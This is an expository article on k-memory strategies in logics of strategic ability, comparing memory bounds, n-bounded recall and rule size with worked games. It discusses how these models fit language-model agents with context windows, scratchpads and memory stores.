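# Bounded-memory strategies as models of AI agents with limited context, scratchpads and memory stores

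## What is a strategy with k memory states?

A strategy with k memory states is a rule for acting that a machine with k states can carry out. At each step, the machine takes in the agent's current observation, produces an action and moves to one of its k states. That state is the machine's only record of the past. Such machines come from automata theory, the branch of computer science that studies abstract machines. They are also used in logics of strategic ability, formal languages for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the other agents do.

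Engineers who verify systems of interacting programs want an algorithm that decides whether statements of that kind are true. How much the agents can remember affects both the answer and whether any algorithm can find it. The topic is now also relevant to agents built on language models. These agents read a limited amount of text at each step, write notes to themselves and look up old material in files. A machine with k states is an obvious first model of such an agent, but it may not be a good one.

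### Games and coalitions

The setting is a *concurrent game structure*, a finite graph on which several agents choose actions at once. It specifies the states, the agents, the actions available to each agent in each state (always at least one), and a transition function that gives the next state for every combination of available actions. Labels mark the states where a given fact holds, such as "the gate is open". Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman use these structures in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* to model open systems, whose behaviour depends on their environment as well as their own state.

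*Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) gives a small example. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a loop with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Each robot either pushes or waits. If both do the same thing, the carriage stays put. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, or from 2 back to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, it moves in the opposite direction.

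A *play* is an infinite sequence of states that legal choices can produce, and a *history* is a finite prefix of a play. A *coalition* is any set of agents. The central formula, $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\varphi$, means that coalition $A$ can force $\varphi$. It is true in a state when the members of $A$ have strategies, one each, that together make $\varphi$ hold on every play that can follow, whatever the other agents do.

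Suppose the carriage is at position 0. Robot 1 cannot force it to position 1, because robot 2 may push at the same time. Together they can move it there if robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits. Robot 1 alone can keep the carriage away from position 1 for ever. It waits at position 0, where robot 2 can only leave the carriage in place or send it to position 2. At position 2 it pushes, so the carriage either stays there or returns to 0.

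Older temporal logics could express only that some play has a property or that all plays do. Alur and colleagues give the example of a processor that needs to read a memory cell. There may be a play in which it reads the cell only because all the other processors cooperate. The coalition formula for that processor alone is true only if it can read the cell no matter what the others do.

*Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) allows only one temporal requirement after each coalition: that something holds at the next step, always holds, or holds until something else does. Its extension ATL* allows any combination of these requirements. For example, an ATL* formula can state that a controller can ensure that either requests stop arriving after some point or grants occur infinitely often.

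### When different states look alike

So far each robot has seen exactly where the carriage is. Under *imperfect information*, some different states look the same to an agent. Formally, each agent has an equivalence relation that sorts the states into groups, and at each step the agent learns only which group the current state is in. That group is its *observation*. The agent must have the same legal actions in every state of a group, since otherwise it could use them to tell the states apart. Its strategy must also pick the same action after any two histories that gave it the same sequence of observations.

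Bulling and Jamroga limit robot 1 to perceiving the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2, and robot 2 to perceiving its texture, which is the same at 0 and 1. Robot 1's plan for avoiding position 1 was to wait at 0 and push at 2. That plan no longer works, because robot 1 cannot tell 0 and 2 apart.

Memory does not help robot 1. Suppose the carriage starts at 0 and robot 1 knows this. It cannot safely push first, because robot 2 may wait, and the carriage would then move to 1. So robot 1 waits. The carriage is now at 2 if robot 2 pushed and still at 0 if it did not. The colour is the same in both cases, so robot 1 cannot work out where the carriage is, even with a perfect record of its observations. Waiting again fails if the carriage is at 2 and robot 2 pushes, and pushing fails if the carriage is at 0 and robot 2 waits.

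Definitions of ability also differ in what an agent must know before an ability counts as its own. Suppose robot 1 tries to keep the carriage away from position 2, starting from 0. It succeeds if it pushes when it sees the colour shared by 0 and 2, and waits when it sees the colour of 1. But robot 1 cannot know that this strategy works, because it cannot tell whether the carriage is already at 2. Bulling and Jamroga call this an objective ability without the subjective one. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) uses the more demanding sense, in which a coalition's strategies must succeed from every state that some member cannot distinguish from the actual one.

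### From no memory to all of it

A *strategy* gives an agent's next action from what the agent has observed so far. A strategy with *perfect recall* may use the entire sequence of observations, while a *memoryless* strategy uses only the current one. A *k-memory* strategy is one that a machine with k internal states can carry out. Memoryless strategies are the case k = 1. Every k-memory strategy is also a (k + 1)-memory strategy, because adding a state that the machine never enters doesn't change its actions. A *finite-memory* strategy is a k-memory strategy for some finite k, with no upper limit on k.

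How much a memoryless strategy restricts an agent depends on what the modeller counts as part of the agent and what as part of the world. A robot with no internal memory can still act on a logbook if the logbook is part of the state it observes. Bulling and Jamroga prove that if exactly one history leads from the start of a game to each state, an agent with perfect information can force anything with a memoryless strategy that it could force with perfect recall, because each state determines the history that led to it. For an AI agent that keeps notes in a file, it is hard to decide where the agent ends and the world begins.

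The machine itself has a set of k memory states, an initial state $m_0$, an update function $T$ and an output function $G$. If the machine is in memory state $m_t$ at step $t$ and the agent observes $o_t$, then

$$a_t = G(m_t, o_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = T(m_t, o_t).$$

The first equation gives the action and the second gives the next memory state. Vester calls the device a deterministic finite-state transducer. Automata theorists also call it a Mealy machine, a finite machine whose output depends on both its current input and its state. Because $G$ receives $o_t$ directly, the agent can respond to an observation at once and needs memory only for earlier ones. $T$ does not need the agent's action as an input because $m_t$ and $o_t$ already determine it.

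A waiting game from Vester shows the machine at work. A single agent has two actions, *wait* and *go*. It wins if it waits in the first two rounds and goes in the third; any other opening loses. The agent recognises the starting state, but all the later states, including the winning and losing ones, look the same to it. Call the two observations "start" and "inside". Give the machine two memory states, A and B, with A as the initial one, and these rules:

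- in A, on "start": wait, and stay in A;
- in A, on "inside": wait, and move to B;
- in B, on "inside": go, and stay in B.

The remaining combination, B with "start", never comes up, so any entry will do. Four rounds run like this:

| Round | Actual state | Observation | Memory before | Action | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | starting state | start | A | wait | A |
| 2 | one wait done | inside | A | wait | B |
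| 3 | two waits done | inside | B | go | B |
| 4 | won | inside | B | go | B |

The agent observes "inside" in both round 2 and round 3, but the right action differs, so it can distinguish the two rounds only by its memory state. A memoryless agent must choose one action for "inside". If it chooses *go*, it goes too early, in round 2, and if it chooses *wait*, it never goes. In round 4 the agent has won but can't observe this, and its further actions make no difference.

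The machine can store a summary of its past observations instead of the most recent observations themselves. Here it stores a count, but it could also store whether some event ever happened, however long ago. This is how k-memory strategies differ from strategies with *n-bounded recall*, which can use only the last n observations.

A machine needs one action and one next memory state for each pair of a memory state and an observation. With k memory states, b observations and c actions, there are therefore at most $(kc)^{kb}$ machines. In the waiting game, this gives 256 machines with two memory states and 4 in the memoryless case. Many machines behave identically, but their number is finite for every k, whereas perfect recall allows infinitely many strategies in a game that goes on forever and keeps offering the agent a real choice.

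When a coalition has several members, each runs its own machine with its own k states, and no machine can read another's memory. The bound applies only to the coalition. For $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\varphi$ to be true, $\varphi$ must hold on every play that the coalition's machines leave possible, so the agents outside $A$ may behave as if they remembered everything. "Not $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\varphi$" means that $A$ has no k-memory strategy that forces $\varphi$, which can be true even if $A$ could force $\varphi$ with one more memory state.

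### Where the definition came from

Alur and colleagues presented a first version of ATL at a conference in 1997 and published the full article in 2002. Their strategies depend on the whole history. But they note that when every agent sees the full state, strategies with finite memory can win whenever strategies with unlimited memory can, and that plain ATL requires no memory. Their last section considers agents who see only part of the state. In that setting, no algorithm can check formulas in general for coalitions that must cooperate.

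Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, responded with a variant in which each agent has a given memory, and defended it as a fairly realistic compromise that requires a reasonable amount of computation. Schobbens also introduced the labels that the field still uses, in which I or i stands for perfect or imperfect information, and R or r for perfect recall or none. ATL with the subscript "iR", for example, concerns agents with imperfect information and perfect recall.

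That left a gap between r and R. *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2022) describes two proposals from 2009 for filling it. One limited both how many histories a strategy can tell apart and how long those histories can be. The other added bounded memory to a logic in which agents stay committed to strategies they have already adopted. Vester's 2013 paper introduced a series of levels between r and R, one for each k and another for finite memory of any size. Later work addressed other questions about the same kind of agent. For instance, *On Composition of Bounded-Recall Plans* (Deuser and Naumov, 2020) works out how much memory an agent needs to carry out one plan after another.

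Researchers have not agreed on a standard bound. Malvone (2023), in *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems*, considers memoryless strategies too weak and perfect recall too strong to describe what agents can do, and favours "natural" strategies instead. These are ordered lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action", and a strategy's size is the total length of its conditions. Belardinelli and colleagues argue more simply for some bound, because any system built in practice has limited storage. That is hard to dispute, but the limit may never be small enough to matter.

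### The loop of a language-model agent

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are numbers standing for pieces of text, and produces more tokens. An agent runs such a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

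Codex sends the conversation so far with every call, and the server keeps no record of it between calls. An earlier step can influence the next action only if some trace of it is in the prompt or in something the agent can look up. The agent's memory is therefore in the text outside the model.

The *context window*, written $N$, is the largest number of tokens the model can read at one step. In practice, the tokens it is producing also count toward this limit. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for others. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot, so $N$ is an upper limit on what the model can use.

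A *scratchpad* is text that the model writes for itself and rereads at later steps. The usual example is the reasoning that many models produce before they answer, though whether it works as memory depends on a setting. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default. For older models, the company's software removes it after the turn ends, so the agent keeps its conclusions but not the reasoning behind them.

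The *context manager* is the software that decides which text is placed in the window at each step. It is needed because the conversation can outgrow the window. When the token count passes a threshold, Codex compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Bolin explains that in an early version, the replacement was a summary that the model wrote on request. Other managers delete only old tool results, and some chat programs drop the oldest messages first.

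A *memory store* is storage outside the context window, such as files or a database, that the agent can write to and read from. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, in its internal tests of search agents, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29 per cent over the baseline, and that adding a memory store brought the gain to 39 per cent. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but they fit the general pattern that what an agent stores, and where, affects what it can do even when the model is the same.

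### Two questions about the model

The agent's loop seems to fit the machine of $m_0$, $T$ and $G$ quite well. The observation is a tool result or a user's message, and the action is a tool call or an answer. The memory state is the text that survives from one step to the next. The model supplies the output function, and the appending and compacting of text make up the update function. One difference is that $T$ and $G$ are separate tables in Vester's machine, whereas a language model that writes its own notes and summaries helps carry out both functions.

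A strategy with k memory states may not be a faithful model of an AI agent. The agent's context window is finite, which supports modeling it as a finite machine, but a million-token window can hold so many different texts that "k memory states" may be true but useless. A memory store can also grow, while k is fixed. Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, and the machine above has none. A context manager that drops the oldest messages looks more like n-bounded recall than like a machine that can choose what it keeps.

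The second question is whether a memory bound makes verification *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm always halts with the right answer. The verification task here is *model checking*, which is deciding whether a given formula is true in a given game structure. In general, no such algorithm exists under perfect recall and imperfect information. Fixing k makes the problem decidable again, but with a tradeoff.

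Computer scientists state such prices as complexity classes, which describe how the cost grows with the size of the input, here mainly the game structure and the formula:

- **P** (also PTIME): the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size.
- **Δ₂ᵖ** (Delta-2-P): as P, except that the algorithm may also call on an oracle that instantly answers any question in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly.
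- **PSPACE**: the working memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, while the time may be much longer.
- **EXPTIME**: the running time may grow exponentially, like $2^n$ or $2^{n^2}$.
- **2EXPTIME**: the running time may grow doubly exponentially, like $2^{2^n}$.

Each class contains the ones above it in the list. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

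## How many memory states does a task need?

A limit of k memory states matters only if the task needs more than k. Suppose the task requires a single fixed behaviour, given by a rule $f$ that assigns an action to every finite sequence of observations. Call two sequences *equivalent* if $f$ prescribes the same actions after both, whatever the agent observes from then on. The smallest machine that carries out $f$ has exactly one memory state for each class of equivalent sequences, so no finite machine can carry out $f$ if there are infinitely many classes.

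The proof uses the fact that a machine's actions depend only on its memory state and on new observations. If two sequences leave the machine in the same state, it will act identically from then on, so sequences that are not equivalent must leave it in different states. Conversely, the classes themselves can serve as memory states. When observation $o$ arrives after the sequence $h$, the machine outputs $f(ho)$ and moves to the class of $ho$. This works because any other member of $h$'s class would give the same action and the same next class.

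This is a version of the Myhill–Nerode theorem for agents. The classical theorem is about automata that accept or reject finite words. *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs* (Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove, 2021) uses the same idea to study games.

A monitor that sounds an alarm at every step once it has seen two errors in a row needs three memory states: "alarm on", "alarm off, last observation an error" and "alarm off, last observation fine". A monitor that signals whenever the numbers of logins and logouts so far are equal needs infinitely many states, because the difference between the two totals can grow without limit and each possible difference requires different responses to later events.

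A task usually leaves the agent some freedom, so many behaviours may succeed at it. The number of states the task needs is the fewest with which an agent can succeed. A proof that k − 1 states are too few must show that no machine of that size succeeds.

### Waiting and then going

Such a proof takes a few lines for Vester's waiting game. In the game's simplest form, the agent sees the full state, nothing changes while it waits, and it must wait exactly k − 1 rounds before it goes. The goal in ATL* is $X^k p$, which means p holds exactly k steps from now.

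A machine with k states, numbered 1 to k, can win. It waits in each state before the last and moves to the next one, and in state k it goes.

A machine with k − 1 states cannot wait until round k and then go. Let $m_1, \dots, m_k$ be its memory states at the start of the first k rounds. At least two of them must be the same, say $m_i = m_j$ with $i < j$. While the machine waits, it receives the same observation every round, so its memory state alone determines its action and its next memory state. From round $i$ on, it therefore repeats itself every $j - i$ rounds, and its action in round k is the one it took $j - i$ rounds earlier. So it either went too early or waits in round k too.

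In the earlier version of the game, k memory states allow k waits, because the agent can identify the first round by looking.

These numbers are counts of states, and k states hold only $\log_2 k$ bits. An agent that must wait for a million rounds needs about a million memory states, but it could store the count in 20 bits, which takes very little text.

### What an extra state adds

Vester compares the levels of memory for formulas $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\varphi$ in which $\varphi$ contains no further coalition formula:

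| Logic | What agents see | From k to k + 1 memory states | From finite memory to perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | full state | no gain | no gain |
| ATL* | full state | gain | no gain |
| ATL | part of the state | gain | gain |
| ATL* | part of the state | gain | gain |

"Gain" in the table means that in at least one game, though not necessarily in most, the additional memory lets a coalition force something new. The "no gain" results extend to formulas of any shape. Where there is a gain, more memory can also make a formula false if the formula denies that a coalition has some ability.

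The first row holds because ATL goals are simple. Doyen and Raskin, in *Games with Imperfect Information*, describe the standard method for reaching a target. It starts with the set of target states and repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition can force the play into the set at the next step, until there are no more to add. Each state's rank is the number of the pass that added it. The coalition wins by always choosing actions that force the rank down, which requires knowing only the current state. If the goal is to stay safe, the coalition chooses actions that keep it among the states from which it can stay safe for ever.

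The waiting game shows that k + 1 memory states can achieve more than k. Perfect recall can also achieve more than any finite memory, so for some tasks no finite machine is large enough. In Vester's example, two cooperating agents who see different things must simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited storage.

### Goals for plays that never end

Most exact results about memory come from a simpler kind of game. Two players, usually called Eve and Adam, move a token along the edges of a graph that both can see in full. Each edge has a colour, and Eve wins if the infinite sequence of colours along the token's path belongs to a given set. Vester reduces coalition games with full information to this form. Eve plays the coalition, and Adam plays everyone else and sees Eve's choice before making his own.

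A goal is *ω-regular* if a finite automaton that reads the colours can determine whether the play meets it. Every goal in the table above is ω-regular. Büchi and Landweber proved in 1969 that when a finite game has an ω-regular goal, the winner can win with a finite machine. An algorithm can find the winner and build the machine, as Thomas notes in lecture slides on the theorem. Gurevich and Harrington extended the finite-machine result to infinite graphs in 1982.

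Bouyer and colleagues proved a converse. If, on every finite or infinite graph, both players can play as well as possible with a finite machine that reads only the colours, then the goal must be ω-regular. The condition has to cover both players because, for some goals that are not ω-regular, one player needs no memory and the other needs infinite memory.

The number of memory states a task needs can be finite but very large. *How Much Memory is Needed to Win Infinite Games?* (Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz, 1997) gives an example. In each round, Adam picks one of n letters, and Eve replies with a number from 1 to n. Eve wins if the highest number she picks infinitely often equals the number of different letters Adam picks infinitely often.

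Eve can win by keeping a list of the letters, with the most recently picked first. When Adam picks a letter, she replies with its position in the list and then moves it to the front. Suppose Adam picks exactly m letters infinitely often. Eventually he picks no others, so those m letters fill the first m positions, and Eve never again replies with a number above m. She replies with m infinitely often, because whichever letter is in position m eventually gets picked. A list of n letters has n! possible orders, so n! memory states are enough.

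Dziembowski and colleagues prove by induction that Eve's machine needs at least n! states. If Adam leaves out one letter, Eve faces the game for n − 1 letters. By the induction hypothesis, her machine then contains a loop with at least (n − 1)! states, on which Adam uses all the remaining letters and Eve never replies n. Each letter that Adam might leave out gives one such loop. No two of these loops can share a state, because Adam could then steer the machine around both forever, using all n letters while Eve never replied n, and she would lose. The n loops therefore contain at least n · (n − 1)! = n! states in total.

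With ten letters, the graph has 20 positions and Eve needs 3,628,800 memory states. She uses them only to store the order of the ten letters, which fits in 22 bits. Dziembowski and colleagues make a similar point in proposing to describe a strategy as several small machines running in parallel, for instance one for each place in the list. The size of this description grows only polynomially with n.

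Their paper also gives the exact memory for every *Muller* goal, which is a goal that depends only on which colours appear infinitely often. The calculation uses a tree of colour sets that Zielonka introduced. The set of all colours is at the root. Below a set that wins for Eve come its largest losing subsets, and below a losing set come its largest winning subsets. Then count upwards from the bottom:

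- a set with nothing below it counts as 1;
- a winning set gets the sum of the numbers below it, because Eve must keep breaking out of each losing subset in turn and remember which is next;
- a losing set gets the largest of the numbers below it, because Eve pursues the different winning subsets in separate regions of the graph and can reuse her memory states.

The number at the root is how many memory states the goal needs. *On the size of good-for-games Rabin automata* (2022) gives an example with colours a, b and c, where Eve wins if the colours that appear infinitely often are exactly {a, b}, {a, c} or {b}. The full set loses, and below it are {a, b} and {a, c}. The node {a, b} gets 1 because it has one maximal losing subset, {a}, while {a, c} gets 2 because it has two, {a} and {c}. The root gets the larger number, so the goal needs two memory states, which Eve uses when she has to alternate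 between a and c.

A small change to a goal can greatly change how many memory states it needs. To visit k places infinitely often, Eve needs at most k memory states, because she can go round them in a fixed order. To visit each place at least once, in any order, she may need far more, because she might not get another chance to visit a place and so must remember which ones remain. *Generalised Reachability Games* (2026) gives an upper bound of $2^k - 1$ memory states for Eve and $\binom{k}{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}$ for Adam, who tries to stop her. For ten places, these bounds are 1,023 and 252.

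Adam needs less memory because he can treat some different histories alike. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2024), in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, explain this for games where the goal is to avoid something bad. Suppose a player must prevent the colours a and b from both appearing. After a, only b is dangerous, and after b, only a is. Before either has appeared, the plan for "after a" is also safe. The player can therefore be in three situations without having lost, but two memory states suffice. In general, the player needs as many states as the largest group of situations in which none is at least as demanding as another. In Adam's case the situations are sets of visited places, and a plan that works after Eve has visited many places also works if she has visited only some of them.

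Casares and Ohlmann (2025), in *The memory of $\omega$-regular and BC($\Sigma_2^0$) objectives*, showed that the problem of determining how many memory states are needed for ω-regular goals in general is in NP. Before that, nobody knew whether any algorithm could solve it. The input is a deterministic automaton for the goal, whose number of states is already an upper bound on the memory.

An automaton can be much larger than the formula it comes from. *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015) considers a temporal logic that can require something to happen within a bounded delay. Strategies for goals written in this logic may need a number of memory states doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that bound is tight.

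Goals about averages can require infinite memory even when the agent sees everything. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step at its post and 0 for each step at a checkpoint. It must visit the checkpoint infinitely often and still average 1 per step in the long run. A finite-memory agent with nobody else to react to ends up in a cycle, so it spends a fixed share of its time at the checkpoint and its average stays below 1. An agent with perfect recall can make its visits increasingly rare, which brings its long-run average to 1. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) shows that adding such goals to ATL* separates finite memory from perfect recall. When there is only one average to maintain, however, finite memory can come arbitrarily close to the required value.

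An opponent can increase the memory a task needs. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports that for some goals, finite memory is enough when either player acts alone, but not when the two play each other.

### Seeing only part of the state

When the agent cannot see the full state, even a simple goal may require memory. Doyen and Raskin illustrate this with three coins on a table. The agent cannot see them, but it learns how many show heads. At the start, the opponent chooses one coin to show tails, and the other two show heads. In each round, the agent names a coin and the opponent turns it over. The agent wins if all three show heads and loses if all three show tails.

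A memoryless agent cannot guarantee a win. If it names the same coin regardless of what it hears, it may turn that coin back and forth forever. If it names one coin on hearing "two heads" and another on hearing "one head", it loses when the coin it never names is the one that started as tails.

Two memory states, A and B, are enough. In A the agent always names coin 1, and it moves to B after hearing "one head". In B it names coin 2 on "two heads" and coin 3 on "one head". The longest game goes like this:

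| Round | Actual coins | Heads reported | Arrangements still possible | Memory | Coin named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HHT | 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | A | 1 |
| 2 | THT | 1 | THT, TTH | A | 1 |
| 3 | HHT | 2 | HHT, HTH | B | 2 |
| 4 | HTT | 1 | HTT | B | 3 |
| 5 | HTH | 2 | HTH | B | 2 |

After round 5, all three coins show heads. If the opponent may also swap the two coins that the agent did not name, no amount of memory guarantees a win. The agent can still win with probability 1 if it names a coin at random when two show heads and names the same coin again when only one does.

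The fourth column shows a general method. The agent keeps track of the set of states that the game could be in. If that set is $s$, the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, the new set is

$$s' = \mathrm{post}_a(s) \cap o,$$

where $\mathrm{post}_a(s)$ contains every state that $a$ can lead to from a state in $s$. Doyen and Raskin treat these sets as the positions of a new game, in which the agent always knows its position. Reaching a target or staying safe requires no memory in the new game, so one memory state per set is enough in the original. A game with n states has up to $2^n - 1$ such sets. A single agent therefore never needs infinite memory for these goals, unlike Vester's pair of agents with different views. It may need much less than one state per set, as the coins show: five sets come up, but two memory states suffice.

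Sometimes exponential growth is unavoidable. Berwanger and Doyen (2008), in *On the Power of Imperfect Information*, prove this with loops whose lengths are the first n prime numbers. The opponent secretly places a token on one loop, and all positions look the same to the agent. At each step the token moves forward one place and the agent names a loop. The agent loses if it names the token's loop just as the token completes a lap. At step t, a loop is safe to name only if its length does not divide t. With loops of length 2, 3 and 5, there is a safe choice at every step up to 29 and none at step 30.

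To keep choosing safely, the agent has to know enough about t to tell which primes divide it. Ten loops have only 129 positions in total, but a safe choice exists at every step before step 6,469,693,230. Berwanger and Doyen use counters of this kind to construct games that the agent can win by staying safe forever. The size of these games is polynomial in n, but the number of memory states that any winning strategy needs is at least exponential in n. The agent would need no memory if it could see the token.

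## Is remembering the last n observations the same as having k memory states?

The two limits differ, and neither is always stricter than the other. A machine with three memory states can follow a strategy that no agent restricted to its last n observations can, however large n is. But a machine may need thousands of states to imitate an agent that remembers only its last five observations.

Researchers use the same words for both, so the difference is easy to miss. Deuser and Naumov use "bounded recall" for a limit on the number of states in a Mealy machine, which is a k-memory bound. They note that other logicians use the term for memory of the last n states of the game, and that others count memory in "cells", which are similar to bits. Ten cells allow about 1,024 memory states.

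### The shell game

An agent with *n-bounded recall* chooses its action by applying a fixed rule $f$ to its last n observations:

$$a_t = f(o_{t-n+1}, \dots, o_t).$$

During the first n − 1 steps there are fewer than n observations, and $f$ uses all of them. With n = 1 the agent is memoryless, and with no limit on n it has perfect recall. Some papers number these differently. For example, *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu, 2020) gives a memoryless agent a "window size" of 0. In its example, a train queues for a tunnel and gives up after waiting three time steps, and a window size of 5 is enough for the train to tell how long it has waited.

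Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate n-bounded recall with a shell game, which they also use to time a model checker. A Shuffler puts a ball in one of N shells while a Guesser watches. The Shuffler then turns the shells over, and the Guesser must wait m steps before pointing to one. The shells never change places, so the Guesser only has to remember where the ball went. Here is a game with two shells, a wait of three steps and a Guesser who remembers three observations, next to a machine with two memory states:

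| Guesser observes | Last three observations | Machine's memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| empty table | empty table | 1 |
| ball in shell 2 | empty table, ball in 2 | 2 |
| wait 1 | empty table, ball in 2, wait 1 | 2 |
| wait 2 | ball in 2, wait 1, wait 2 | 2 |
| wait 3, time to point | wait 1, wait 2, wait 3 | 2 |

When the Guesser has to point, its last three observations no longer include the ball. Remembering a fourth would have been enough to win. In general, the window must cover the sight of the ball and all m waiting steps, so the Guesser can win exactly when n > m, regardless of the number of shells.

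The machine, by contrast, needs N memory states however long the wait. It needs one for each place the ball could be, because the Guesser must act differently in each case even though it sees the same thing at the end. With two shells and a wait of a million steps, the Guesser needs either a window of 1,000,001 observations or a single bit of memory.

The same paper also describes a coercer who wants to punish a voter unless she proves she voted for a certain candidate. If the coercer decides t steps after seeing the proof, they must remember the last n observations, with n > t, to carry out the threat. Two memory states, "punish" and "spare", would be enough for any delay. A modeller who let the coercer remember only the last t observations would wrongly conclude that the coercer could not carry out the threat.

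### Why no window can replace three memory states

In the shell game a long enough window always works, because the wait has a fixed length. Belardinelli and colleagues prove a stronger separation with a machine whose behaviour depends on which of two observations, $s$ or $s'$, arrives first. It stays in its first state until one of them arrives. If $s$ arrives first, it moves to its second state and takes action *a* from then on. If $s'$ arrives first, it moves to its third state and takes action *b* from then on.

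For any n, an agent with n-bounded recall has the same window after $s$ followed by n more observations as after $s'$ followed by the same n observations, so it must act the same way after both histories. But the machine takes *a* after one and *b* after the other. The paper states the result for windows whose length is polynomial in a given bound, but the argument works for every finite window.

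This comparison of the two strategies covers all conceivable sequences of observations. In a particular game, later observations might keep repeating the early information, so a short window could be enough. But they need not. In the shell game, if the Shuffler can prolong the wait for as long as he likes and all waiting steps look the same, no finite window lets the Guesser win, while N memory states still do.

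### Why a short window can take thousands of memory states

For the other half of the comparison, Belardinelli and colleagues use a brief counting argument, which the following strategy illustrates. Suppose the agent can tell all the states in a set $S$ apart, and at each step it must answer "same" if the current state equals the one n − 1 steps earlier, and "different" otherwise. Psychologists use a test of this kind, called n-back, to measure working memory. To do this, the agent needs only its last n observations.

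Two different sequences of n − 1 observations, $u$ and $v$, must differ at some position i. If the same further observations follow both, and the i-th of these equals $u_i$, the right answer at that step is "same" after $u$ and "different" after $v$. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, each of the $|S|^{n-1}$ possible sequences therefore needs its own memory state. The exponent is n − 1 and not n because the current observation does not have to be stored.

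With |S| = 10 and n = 5, this makes $10^4$ = 10,000 memory states. A machine that can imitate any strategy with 5-bounded recall may also need states for the first few steps, when the window is not yet full. Including those, 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 states are always enough.

These figures assume that any state can follow any other. If each of the ten states had only two possible successors, there would be at most 10 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 80 sequences of four states to store.

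Every strategy with n-bounded recall is a finite-memory strategy, but some finite-memory strategies have no equivalent with n-bounded recall for any n. Belardinelli and colleagues conclude that memory and recall are "orthogonal". This is right only about the size of the bounds, since a small bound of one kind can require a huge bound of the other.

A real memory test also requires a machine to have many states, though a short window of observations is enough. Deuser and Naumov describe an experiment by Inoue and Matsuzawa in which the numbers 1 to 9 appear at random places on a screen. Once a chimpanzee touches the 1, white squares cover the other numbers, and the animal has to touch them in order. One chimpanzee, Ayumu, managed all nine. A window of eight observations is enough because the first observation shows the whole order and only one square is left for the ninth touch. Deuser and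 Naumov's machine for the task has 9! + 1 = 362,881 states. A machine that stored only the order of the eight covered squares would need 8! = 40,320. No machine can have fewer, because each order requires different touches and the screen doesn't show the order once the numbers are covered.

### The length of the rules

Neither bound limits how complicated the agent's reaction to its input can be. Deuser and Naumov point out that a machine with a single memory state can pass the chimpanzee test if the numbers always appear in the same arrangement, because the correct order is then built into its output table. Such an agent is as simple as possible by both measures, though its table might be enormous.

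The "natural strategies" that Malvone favours over memoryless ones address this. They come from a 2017 paper by Jamroga, Malvone and Murano, in *Reasoning about Natural Strategic Ability*, who wanted to describe plans that people can understand, memorise and carry out. A railway ticket machine is useless if the only way to get a ticket is too complicated for most customers. A simple plan for buying one has three rules, and the customer follows the first rule whose condition holds:

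1. If you have no ticket and have not selected one, select.
2. If you have no ticket and have selected one, pay.
3. Otherwise, do nothing.

The size of this plan, counted in logical symbols, is 10. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle^{\le k}\varphi$ then means that $A$ can force $\varphi$ with rules of total size at most $k$. This $k$ doesn't count memory states, and it applies to the whole coalition, whereas Vester gives each member its own $k$. Jamroga and colleagues suggest that game designers could define a game's difficulty as the size of the smallest strategy that wins it.

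For agents with memory, the conditions are patterns over the whole history. In the paper's example, an agent digs for gold as long as every moment so far has been safe. At the first unsafe moment, she shoots if she has a gun and runs if she does not. She hides if the last two moments were unsafe, and in all other cases she does nothing. Her conditions have 27 symbols when written as patterns.

A machine needs three memory states to do the same: "always safe so far", "unsafe a moment ago" and "safe a moment ago, but unsafe at some point before". No finite window is enough, because after a safe stretch longer than the window, the agent still has to know whether anything unsafe happened earlier to decide whether to dig.

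For comparison, take a monitor that signals whenever there was an error exactly 20 steps ago. The three measures rank these strategies very differently:

| Strategy | Window needed | Memory states needed | Size of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket buyer | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Gold digger | no finite window | 3 | 27 |
| Error 20 steps ago | 21 | 1,048,576 | 46 |

The monitor needs $2^{20}$ memory states because it must store whether there was an error at each of the previous 20 steps. Its rule is short because it can be written as the pattern "an error, then any 20 observations".

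Jamroga and colleagues prove that rules with such patterns can express exactly the finite-memory strategies, and that turning rules into a machine can make them exponentially larger, as with the monitor. They also state that the reverse translation increases size only polynomially, but the proof they sketch is doubtful for machines with loops. Automata theorists have known since the 1970s that a pattern equivalent to a finite automaton can be exponentially longer than the automaton, so a small machine may not always have short rules.

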